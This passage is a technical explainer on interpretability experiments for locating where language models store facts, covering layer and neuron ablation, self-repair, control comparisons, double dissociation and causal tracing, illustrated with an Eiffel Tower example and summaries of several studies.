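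Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which they call counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the half steps well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). This is good evidence against a sudden switch, although another smooth curve might fit too. The test covers only true-or-false verdicts, and they chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be much lower elsewhere.

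Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the components tested. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 30% estimate, which is a share of a head's direct effect rather than of the response. Also, swapping a neuron's activity for its value on a matched statement may not shrink the final state the way removing a head's output does.

The two explanations have different implications for where the fact is stored. If a backup component takes over when a layer is removed, that component can produce the answer, perhaps from a second copy of the fact. If a later block only stops counteracting the layer, there need not be a second copy. Suppose a layer adds 2 to the "Paris" logit and a later block normally subtracts 1.4 in response. Zeroing out the layer then lowers the logit by only 0.6. This drop correctly measures how much the output depends on the layer, but the layer could still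 be the only place that stores the fact.

Layers in many newer models also oppose each other in ordinary use. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. They then scaled one layer's output up and down in Llama 3.1 8B, and the next layer opposed the output more strongly as it grew. When they removed the output, the next layer often added a vector in the same direction as the missing one, particularly early in the model.

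Skipping a layer in these models may therefore cause the next layer to replace some of what is missing. Patrawala and colleagues warn that this replacement could be separate from the ordinary correction, which they did not find in GPT-2 or Phi. But GPT-2 small has backup heads, so correction between neighbouring layers can't be the only source of self-repair.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the compensation in GPT-2 XL into parts. When ten attention heads were zeroed together, the output was 0.97 logits higher than it would have been if the rest of the model had not responded. Backup accounted for 0.51 of this, and the rest came from normalisation and from heads that stopped suppressing the answer. The paper defines backup as the net change in all the other heads and MLP blocks, so it could include unidentified components that also stopped suppressing the answer.

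### Facts that take several layers to look up

Zeroing out a layer that helps recall a fact might cause only a small drop because other layers compensate. Several layers may also recall the fact together. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied this in Pythia 2.8B, using the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave one example, about Tiger Woods and golf, and then an athlete's name, and the model had to supply the sport. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

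They describe the recall as three stages:

1. Attention in the first two layers (0 and 1) brings the parts of the name together at its last token.
2. MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into information about the athlete, including the sport.
3. Later attention heads, especially one in layer 16, carry the sport to the position where the model makes its prediction.

To see when the sport becomes available, the team built a simple classifier from the weights of the layer 16 head. It reads a sport from the residual stream at the last token of the name. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with the classifier at that token lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. When the team applied it to earlier layers, it was right about 90% of the time by layer 6, and its accuracy levelled off at around layer 8.

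The team then mean-ablated all the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards in the lookup stage. A classifier applied to the output of the remaining MLP blocks still identified 85% of the sports by layer 6, and 94% with enough later layers included. Guessing would give about 33%. This is strong evidence that the lookup doesn't need attention from layer 2 onwards, because ablating all those heads at once leaves none of them able to compensate for the others.

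By contrast, ablating the attention block in layer 0 or layer 1 severely damaged performance, but the classifier predicted the sport poorly from those layers' output. A sweep over attention blocks would therefore point to layers where the model is still assembling the name.

The team says it could have ended the lookup stage almost anywhere from layer 4 to layer 15, and believes that the MLP blocks after layer 6 mostly strengthen a signal that is already there. As with the TriviaQA sweep, the accuracies can't show whether each athlete's sport is spread over several layers, because they are averages over athletes. The team also acknowledges that the model may have guessed some of the selected athletes' sports by luck.

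Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at individual facts in more detail in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program. They examined what each neuron adds to the output of models such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and tested the results by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that the model recalls facts through several paths, and that many neurons usually have to be changed before it gets a fact wrong. This fits the earlier result for "knowledge neurons" in BERT.

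The neurons involved were still interpretable, because they generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across neurons and still be identifiable. Looking at what neurons write to the residual stream can reveal contributions that removing a single neuron would miss, either because they are too small or because other components compensate for the loss.

Their single-neuron example also shows the limits of this kind of evidence. A neuron in layer 28 adds "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching off the neuron could weaken both answers, but it seems more natural to say that the neuron helps produce the name they share than that it stores both facts.

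Making the model answer wrongly doesn't prove that the fact is gone, either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap find that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge from models appear to hide it instead.

### Removing several components together

If two layers can replace each other, a researcher has to remove both to see that the model needs at least one of them. A simple measure of this is the excess damage:

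excess = drop without both − drop without the first − drop without the second

In the toy model, the excess drop in the logit for B and C is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4. It would be zero for two layers that contributed independently to the logit. Ahmad and colleagues saw this kind of excess in real models with two core neurons. When they weakened both neurons slightly, later components responded by more than the sum of their responses to weakening each alone. The researchers attribute the excess to the second core neuron, which carries part of the signal when only the first is changed.

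Removing components jointly can also show that a small group is enough to affect a behavior. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does this for the grammar rule that "an" comes before a vowel. The study removed six neurons spread over six layers and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

| Neurons removed from the six layers | Effect on predictions |
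|---|---|
| The six chosen neurons | Median KL divergence of 4.99 |
| Six random neurons | Close to zero for most prompts |
| All MLP neurons except four that are always active | Median KL divergence of 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four | Predictions mostly preserved |

The last row makes this better evidence than the large drop alone. Those six layers have 86,016 MLP neurons, and on most prompts the six neurons were enough even with nearly all the others removed. Removing the six also did more damage than removing nearly all the others, perhaps because the remaining neurons push the prediction in other directions when the six aren't there to counteract them. The same design could work for a fact, though Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that the group of neurons would often have to be larger.

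Removing every possible set of layers soon becomes impractical, because a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, 4,960 sets of three and 201,376 sets of five. A large drop from joint removal also doesn't show which member of the group holds the fact. In the toy model, zeroing A and C removes the answer even though B still has its copy.

The larger problem is general damage, which depends much more on what a researcher removes than on how much. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neuron activations on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the loss by only 2.9%. The removed set changed with the input, so this isn't the same as permanently deleting 92.2% of the neurons. By contrast, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct turned its answer to "What is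 the capital of France?" into garbled characters. As with the super weight in Llama 7B, the damage is too general to show where the fact is stored.

A positive excess does not by itself show that two layers share a fact, because Garcia's joint removals in GPT-2 Medium also did excess damage to ordinary text. To argue that two layers share the Eiffel Tower fact, a researcher would need to show that the excess is larger for that fact than for unrelated facts that the model normally recalls equally well.

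## Experiments that compare the target fact with everything else

Researchers can ask whether ablating a single layer, or a pair of layers, harms the Eiffel Tower fact more than other facts. They can run the same ablation on other prompts, or keep the prompt and ablate something else. The table lists five such comparisons and what equal damage would mean in each.

| Comparison | Example | If the damage is equal, the layer probably... |
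|---|---|---|
| Other facts with the same relation | "The Colosseum is in" | helps the model recall locations, or facts in general |
| Other facts about the same subject | "The Eiffel Tower is made of" | helps it recognise the Eiffel Tower |
| Unrelated text | A page of ordinary prose | does something that most predictions need |
| Random components, matched in number and type | A randomly chosen layer | matters no more than a typical layer |
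| Components found for a different task | The layer that matters most for addition | matters no more to this fact than a layer chosen for something else |

Before the layer is zeroed, the model should assign the correct answer for each control fact about as much probability as it assigns the target's answer, because a probability that starts low can't drop much. The control answers should also differ from the target's, as with counterfactual prompts.

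### Subtracting the general damage

In this invented example, a researcher zeroes two layers separately and records the loss of log-probability in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Layer zeroed | Loss on "Paris" | Average loss on control facts | Average loss on plain text | "Paris" minus control facts | "Paris" minus plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
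| 17 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

A loss of 9.1 nats divides a probability by about 9,000, and a loss of 2.4 divides it by 11. If "Paris" started with a probability of 0.80, that probability falls to 0.00009 without layer 0 and to 0.07 without layer 17. Anyone looking for the largest drop would choose layer 0.

But without layer 0, the answers to the control facts also become about 8,100 times less likely. Subtracting log-probabilities is the same as dividing probabilities, so the difference of 0.1 means that the probability of "Paris" fell by a factor only 1.1 times as large as the factor for the other answers. Without layer 17, the factor for "Paris" was about 8 times as large. Layer 17's smaller drop is therefore much better evidence about the Eiffel Tower fact. Layer 0 behaves like the cornerstone layers in the Llama models, and its large drop is almost no evidence about this fact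 in particular.

The average of 0.3 could hide a lot of variation, so it helps to report where the target ranks among the controls as well as its difference from their average. A loss of 2.4 nats is exceptional if none of 100 control facts loses more than 0.8. But if ten of them lose more than 2.4, the Eiffel Tower fact may just be one of the more fragile ones.

Layer 17 also still has to pass the same-subject test. If zeroing it does 2.3 nats of damage on "The Eiffel Tower is made of", only 0.1 nats of the damage on the location prompt is specific to the tower's location. The layer would then look like a place where the model identifies the monument.

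### When the comparison text hides the damage

Researchers still choose layers by how far the answer's probability drops when those layers are zeroed. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, wanted a signal that would warn of factual errors while a model writes. Using trivia questions the model could answer, they zeroed the MLP outputs of seven neighbouring layers at a time and chose the group that lowered the answer's log-probability most when zeroed. This was layers 12 to 18 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and 20 to 26 in Mistral 7B.

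In their one comparison, removing the chosen layers greatly lowered the probability of answers, names and numbers, but hardly changed that of function words such as "the" and "of". This is a weak control, because a badly damaged model can still predict function words. When Yu and colleagues broke Llama 7B by removing its super weight, "the" became about twice as likely. Content words that the model could copy from the prompt would be a better control, since predicting them takes more than word frequencies.

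The size of the drop is another reason for caution. When Ryu and colleagues compared block types, MLP blocks scored 9.6 and attention blocks 3.9. If these scores are natural logarithms, 9.6 means the answers became about 15,000 times less likely, a larger drop than the one from zeroing layer 0 in the invented example.

They also excluded layers 0 to 7 from the search, reasoning that early layers mostly do low-level language processing. This avoids the layers where zeroing is most likely to cause general damage, but it also rules out an early location without testing it. Google DeepMind's team found that athletes' sports became available in layers 2 to 6 of Pythia 2.8B. This may not matter much for a warning signal, which only has to be useful, but it would matter for a claim about where the fact is stored.

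### Random controls and outlier neurons

The usefulness of a random control depends on how closely its components match the chosen ones. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point to a possible mismatch in studies that claim to find a "language region" in a model. AlKhamissi and others selected the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. They found that zeroing those neurons harmed the model, and took this as evidence of a language network like the one neuroscientists describe in the human brain.

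Some outlier neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity tends to select them because all their values are large. Merely storing those values less precisely can ruin the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues therefore argue that the neurons identified as a language network could be a collection of outliers. They didn't test this directly, and it doesn't obviously explain why the selected neurons also predicted brain recordings better than random neurons did.

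A random sample of the same number of neurons wouldn't be a sufficient control, because it would contain few outliers. The researcher would also need to match the neurons' typical activation size, as Kousar and Zia did when they shuffled the coordinates of a change in an image classifier. Testing the model on something other than language would also help. Hanna and colleagues note that nobody had done this for another proposed region, a set of weights whose removal harmed a model's abilities in many languages. The model may need those weights for everything.

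### Circuits that matter for every task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used both random components and components found for other tasks as controls. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colours of objects described in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. Their procedure had four steps:

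1. For each of 1,000 prompts, estimate how much every attention head and MLP block affects the answer, and keep the top 10%.
2. Define the task's circuit as the components that make this cut on at least half the prompts.
3. Zero the whole circuit and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts.
4. Do the same for a control set drawn at random from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks.

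They estimated the effects in step 1 with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both measure how much a component's activity changes between a prompt and an altered version of it, then multiply that change by an estimate of how sensitive the answer is to that activity. They also repeated the whole procedure with individual MLP neurons in place of heads and blocks.

Two formulas summarise the results:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

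specificity gap = drop on a task without its own circuit − average drop on that task without each of the other five circuits

For example, if a model scores 90% intact, 80% without the control set and 30% without the circuit, the necessity is (80 − 30) / 90 = 0.56. If removing the other tasks' circuits also reduces the score to 30% on average, the specificity gap is zero.

The table gives averages over models and tasks. Reuse is the share of a prompt's important components that also belong to the task's circuit, and its figures are medians.

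| Units in the circuit | Method | Necessity | Specificity gap | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

Removing the circuits of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than removing random controls, and mostly the same components mattered from one prompt to the next. But removing another task's circuit harmed a task almost as much as removing its own. Neuron circuits were far more specific to their task, though the important neurons mostly changed from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani found the same pattern with mean ablation.

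The circuits of heads and blocks aren't specific because they largely consist of the same parts. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits share three heads and 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks. One of those heads sends 7.9 times as much attention to the beginning-of-text marker as to the body of the prompt, so it seems to use the marker as an attention sink. Changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. On average, two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56% of their combined components, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23%.

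Components that belonged to only one of two tasks' circuits were rarely specific to that task either. Addition was the exception, as removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

### Were the sets equal in size?

The random control is hard to match to the circuit. The instruction-tuned Gemma model has 26 MLP blocks, and the EAP-IG circuit for an addition prompt contains 23.9 of them on average. A control drawn from outside the circuit can't include nearly as many, so it has to be smaller or consist mostly of attention heads. This probably inflates the measured necessity of such circuits. RelP circuits in the two Gemma models contain a larger share of heads, which leaves more MLP blocks for the control. Their necessity is only 0.11 and 0.08, compared with 0.47 and 0.63 for EAP-IG, though this may also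 be because RelP missed important components.

The specificity gap has a different problem, because circuits for different tasks vary in size and removing a larger circuit might harm every task more. Averaging over the six tasks cancels most of this effect, since each circuit counts once as a task's own and five times, with a weight of one fifth, among the others. If removing a given circuit lowered every task's score by the same number of points, the average gap would be zero, however much the circuits differed in size. Size alone therefore can't easily explain a gap of 29.4 points, unless the tasks with the largest circuits are also the most fragile.

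The overlap between two circuits also depends on whether one counts components or the connections between them. Hanna and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for ten tasks in five models, and recorded the connections. Two tasks' circuits shared a median of only 11% of their combined connections. Two tasks can evidently use the same MLP blocks but route information between them differently, which an experiment that zeroes whole layers can't detect.

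### What recurs may be the template

Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks except on the indirect-object task, where removing the circuit didn't lower accuracy at all. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the residual stream as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Zeroing the 256 features that recurred across indirect-object sentences left accuracy at 100%, but zeroing the top 10% of features for each individual sentence lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. The likely reason is that the model relies on different features for different sentences.

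They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. A search for where a model stores facts could easily make the same mistake. If a researcher averages over hundreds of prompts of the form "X is in", the components that stand out may be those that process "is in".

How similar the comparison is to the target also makes a big difference. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features that detect grammatical errors, using pairs of sentences that differ in a single word. They required a set of features to pass three tests:

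- Zeroing it makes ungrammatical sentences more likely, by more than zeroing the same number of random features does.
- Zeroing it leaves grammatical sentences nearly unchanged.
- It affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones, again by more than the random features do.

They tested 13 grammatical phenomena in six models, or 78 combinations. In 59 of them, the features did significantly better than random ones on the first test. But the features usually affected well-formed sentences too, so only one combination, in GPT-2, clearly passed all three tests at the same layer.

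Li and Subramani's neurons look much more specific, but the test was easier. It compared a science exam with addition, which have little in common, whereas Hardy and Padó compared almost identical sentences. Neurons that affect answers to factual questions but not addition might still fail to distinguish facts about the Eiffel Tower from facts about the Colosseum.

### Neurons for a single name

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) used much closer comparisons in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or thing. The idea comes from the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. They recorded each neuron's activity at the last token of 200 well-known names, in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump", and selected the neuron with the strongest and most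 consistent response to each name. In Qwen2.5 7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of its 28 layers.

The researchers tested each neuron by multiplying its activity by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. At −3, changing the Obama neuron lowered the score for facts about Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, but the score for Donald Trump fell only to 0.996. The scores are based on log-probabilities, measured against what the model predicts for names it has never seen. Of the 200 candidate neurons, 131 substantially lowered the score for their own entity when changed, without destabilising the model.

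Multiplying by −3 is a stronger intervention than removal. It reverses the neuron's output and triples it, which changes that output four times as much as zeroing would. A neuron could therefore pass this test even if removing it would barely affect the model.

Yona and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment, with another entity's neuron as the control. They replaced the name in a question with "X", inserted an average entity's activity there, and then activated one entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model answered correctly with the real name, activating the right neuron brought the answer back into the top five predictions 63.3% of the time. Activating the wrong neuron did so 1.8% of the time, the same as inserting the average activity alone. They chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may make the result look better than it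 is.

This is good evidence that the neurons are specific to an entity, at least compared with unrelated entities. Related entities are harder to tell apart. In the published list, Japan shares its neuron with the Empire of Japan, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured the activity at that word. But they found the same neuron for "FBI" and its full form, and for "Paris" in several scripts, so the neurons can't simply be responding to one string of letters.

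The neurons also fail the same-subject test, though they aren't meant to pass it. Suppressing the Obama neuron affects many facts about Obama, so that neuron can't be where one of them is stored. Yona and colleagues describe these neurons as access points to facts distributed elsewhere in the network. If the Eiffel Tower has such a neuron, zeroing its layer might lower the probability of "Paris" more than it lowers the probability of the correct cities for other monuments, even if the link to Paris is in a later layer.

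The results were weaker in other model families. Between 33 and 40 of the 200 neurons passed the suppression test in OLMo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OpenLLaMA 7B. In OLMo, suppressing the Obama neuron also reduced recall about Trump.

### Double dissociation

If removing a layer harms factual recall but leaves grammar intact, the layer may be specific to recall, or recall may just be the more fragile ability. Neuropsychologists studying brain injuries faced the same problem, and they usually address it by looking for a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* defines this as a case where one lesion impairs the first function but not the second, and another lesion impairs the second but not the first. In the standard example, damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it.

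Schmidt and Biafora's *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof of why this pattern is stronger evidence. Suppose the scores on both tasks depend only on a single quantity p, such as the overall health of the network, and neither score ever falls when p rises. If the score on the first task is lower after lesion A than after lesion B, p must be lower after A. If the score on the second task is higher after A, p must be higher after A. Since p can't be both lower and higher, such a quantity can't explain both results.

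Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, reported a double dissociation in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They used 30 recall questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and 30 reasoning questions, including puzzles about unfamiliar languages. They disabled layers, heads and neurons that were more active on one type of question than the other.

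| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall group | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning group | −3% | −14% |
| Random group | −2% | −2% |

They classed 15 layers as specialised for recall and only 3 as specialised for reasoning, although the numbers of heads were similar, at 239 and 219 respectively. Disabling all 15 recall layers, more than half the model, would surely have ruined its reasoning too, so the actual intervention must have been smaller. A single random group can't match both disabled sets in size unless those sets were equal.

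Still, unequal sizes alone can't explain this result. If the recall group did more damage only because it was larger, it should also have harmed reasoning more than the reasoning group did. The small number of questions is a bigger worry. With 30 questions of each type, each question counts for 3.3 percentage points, so the difference between a 15% loss and a 2% loss is about four questions.

The two sets of questions also differ in where the model can find the answer. One of Fartale and colleagues' reasoning questions states that Paris is in France and France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The answer is in the prompt, whereas the model has to retrieve the answers to the recall questions from its weights. So the experiment may partly separate recalling information from reading it, which would be useful to know but isn't quite the distinction they draw between recall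 and reasoning.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

A double dissociation rules out a single cause, but it doesn't show that each lesion hit a part dedicated to one function. The usual interpretation assumes that the mind consists of separate modules, an assumption critics have long disputed. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) cites earlier work in which double dissociations arose in artificial neural networks with no clearly separable parts.

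In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles whose workings are completely known. They damaged its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and each time checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
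|---|---|
| No effect on any game | 1,565 |
| Stops one game | 186 |
| Stops two games | 200 |
| Stops all three games | 1,560 |

The 1,560 transistors that stop every game resemble cornerstone layers, and comparing games correctly removes them from the list. The comparison is misleading for the 186 that stop only one game. A transistor that stops only Donkey Kong and another that stops only Space Invaders form a perfect double dissociation, yet neither is dedicated to its game. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program could use. When only one game fails, it is presumably because that game needs a certain operation before its first frame and the other two don't. Jonas and Kording think such a result is unlikely to carry over to other games.

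Each lesion also forced a transistor to stay permanently on instead of removing it, so some of the failures may come from the false signal this sends to the rest of the chip, as with spoofing in a transformer. And a hand-designed chip differs in many ways from a trained network, which may have far more redundancy.

Zeroing a layer can harm the target fact and none of the controls even if the layer doesn't store that fact. Suppose it harms the model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" but not its completions of ten control prompts, all about things with one-word names. The layer may store the tower's location, or it may do something the controls don't require, such as joining "Eiffel" and "Tower" into one name. Even a thousand more controls with one-word names wouldn't reveal this, but a few about landmarks with names like "Brandenburg Gate" might.

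Jonas and Kording suggest that researchers could learn more from lesions if they could control exactly which operation the chip was performing. This is easier with a language model, because researchers can write prompts that change one requirement at a time. They could keep the tower's name and ask about its height, or keep the question and ask about another tower. They could also put the answer in the prompt, so that the model only has to copy "Paris". If the layer still matters in that case, at least part of the original drop had nothing to do with recalling where the tower is.

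## Experiments that restore activity instead of removing it

Most of the experiments so far damage a working model. Causal tracing instead damages the input and tests which internal states are sufficient to restore the answer. Meng and colleagues introduced it in the same study as their edit of the Space Needle's location.

### Causal tracing on the Eiffel Tower prompt

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in". Save every internal state and record the probability of "Paris", p(clean).
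2. Add random noise to the token vectors of "The Eiffel Tower" and run the model again. The words "is in" stay intact, so the prompt still asks for a place, but the model can no longer identify the landmark. Record p(noise).
3. Repeat the noisy run, but overwrite one state, such as the residual stream at "Tower" after layer 15, with the one saved in step 1. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual, and record p(restored).
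4. Do the same for every other layer and token position.

Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = p(clean) − p(noise)

indirect effect = p(restored) − p(noise)

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 with noise, and 0.45 with noise after one state is restored. The total effect is 0.70. Here that term means the effect of the noise, not of ablating a component as in the work on self-repair. The indirect effect is 0.35, so restoring that state recovers half of the probability lost to the noise.

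Restoring the final state at "in" always brings back the full probability, because the model computes its prediction from that state. The peak there in the resulting map therefore doesn't show where the fact is stored. The informative effects are at earlier layers and other tokens.

### The result in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly, using ten samples of noise for each prompt. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, and they report a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

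Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, so for these they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once.

| What they restored | Position | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| One residual stream state, layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 points |
| Ten MLP outputs, centred on layer 17 | Last token of the subject | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the subject | 1.6 points |
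| Ten attention outputs, centred on layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | About 8 points |

The first row was the surprise. One state in the middle of the model, at "Tower" in the running example, recovers just under half of the total effect. (A figure in the study's appendix implies a smaller gain there, of about 6.5 points.)

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that MLP blocks are responsible. The researchers again restored a state at the last subject token, but held all the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the noisy run. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked nearly as well as before. So the early states help mainly because the MLP blocks above them compute something from them. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not produce this pattern.

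From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesise that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject at its last token, that the blocks' outputs add up, and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also propose that any of these MLP blocks could store any fact equally well. If they are right, the Eiffel Tower fact is stored somewhere in the middle layers but doesn't have to be in any particular one.

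Averages also hide differences between facts. When the researchers picked the best state at the last subject token separately for each prompt, the probability of the right answer averaged 19.5%, well above the result for any fixed layer. Some of that gain is luck, since the maximum of 48 noisy numbers is biased upward, but the best layer probably does vary between facts, and the best token certainly does. For a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player". For one low-confidence answer about a musician's instrument, no part of the name was decisive, and the answer "piano" seemed to come from the word "performing".

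### What restoring finds that zeroing misses

Testing for sufficiency avoids some of the errors that zeroing caused in the earlier toy model. Adding noise to the subject stops layer B from recognising the Eiffel Tower, so the probability of "Paris" falls to 0.10. Layer A still adds 5, as it does on every prompt.

| Layer | Drop in "Paris" when zeroed | Gain in "Paris" when restored |
|---|---|---|
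| A, which holds no fact | 0.76 | 0 |
| B, with no backup | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| B, with silent backup C | 0 | 0.76 |
| C, as silent backup | 0 | 0 |
| B or C, when both always add 4 | 0.14 | 0.76 |

Restoring activity does not identify Layer A, because the noise never changed its output. It does identify Layer B, whether or not Layer B has a backup. Only the silent backup goes undetected by both removal and restoration, because it adds nothing in the clean run and its saved output is therefore zero.

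Restoring activity can also miss parts that matter, as Heimersheim and Nanda show by comparing two kinds of circuit. If the answer needs two parts together, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either part is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but removing one has no effect. Zeroing is therefore better for finding parts that work together, and restoring is better for finding parts that can replace each other.

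Restoring a component can bring back the answer even if an earlier layer did the important part, because the component's saved output comes from the clean run, where every earlier layer was working normally. For example, the residual stream at "Tower" after layer 15 contains everything the layers up to that point wrote there. Causal tracing rules out layer A, but like zeroing, it doesn't distinguish storing a fact from carrying it.

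### What the noise and the windows do to the map

The noise is as artificial as a vector of zeros, and the results depend a good deal on its strength. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than in the original study, the model can produce the right answer even when no activity is restored.

Zhang and Nanda tried a more natural corruption on GPT-2 XL. They wrote 145 pairs of matched prompts and swapped one subject for another, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, instead of adding noise. With the swap, the clear peak around layer 16 mostly disappeared. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

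This could mean that noise exaggerates the role of the middle MLP blocks, or that the swap makes the correct answer harder to restore. After the swap, the model is still processing a famous landmark in a European capital, but one that points to a rival answer, "Rome". Restored MLP outputs have to overcome that answer, whereas after noise there may be no strong rival. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results with noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, the swap gave the sharper peak.

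Noise can stop a restoration from working. In the indirect-object task, certain heads pass information to the name mover heads about which name to avoid. Restoring those heads after a swap brought back the whole logit difference (1.04, where 1 is full recovery). Restoring them after noise brought back only 0.49, apparently because the noise had also disrupted other inputs to the name movers. A low score in a causal trace could therefore mean either that the component is unimportant or that the noise damaged too much else for restoring it to have much effect.

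Restoring windows of layers also makes it harder to tell which layers matter. In the original study, a peak "at layer 17" is the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22 together, more than a fifth of the model. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, so the curve will look smooth even if only one or two layers matter.

Restoring a window of layers also makes the peak taller. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs one layer at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sums with the effects of restoring the same layers together. When they corrupted the prompt with noise and measured probability, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sums did. They suggest that a window keeps corrupted information from spreading between its layers, or that the layers do something together that none of them does alone.

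Part of the increase may just come from measuring probability. In the version of the toy model where ten layers each add 0.4 to the "Paris" logit, restoring one layer after noise raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.14, and five such separate gains add up to 0.21. Restoring the five layers together raises the logit to 2 and the probability to 0.45, a gain of 0.35. That is 1.7 times as much, although the layers don't interact. Measuring probability can't explain the whole increase, since Zhang and Nanda usually found a taller peak with other measures too.

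### Replacing the noise with a fitted constant

Li and Janson reran causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with optimal ablation instead of noise. They replaced the subject's token vectors with a constant, which they fitted on 60% of the prompts to make the restored run perform as well as possible and tested on the other 40%. Because the constant is the same for every subject, it removes all information about the subject from those vectors, whereas noise leaves some.

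They report the share of lost probability that a restoration recovers:

share recovered = 1 − average of [p(clean) − p(restored)] / average of [p(clean) − p(corrupted)]

If the restored run gives the answer a higher probability than the clean run did, the shortfall on that prompt counts as zero. The figures below are for windows of five attention layers at the last token of the prompt.

| | Noise | Fitted constant |
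|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the right answer, clean run | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Same, with the subject corrupted | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| Highest share recovered by any window | 20.2% | 42.6% (layers 30–34) |
| Average share for windows centred on layers 15–23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

With noise, nearly every window recovers a little, and the best recovers about three times as much as the average window in the middle of the model. With the constant, the best window recovers 25 times as much as the average. The constant also makes the map precise enough to show single layers. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recover more than 8%, far more than the others, which contradicts the assumption behind using a sliding window that the layers that matter are all next to each other.

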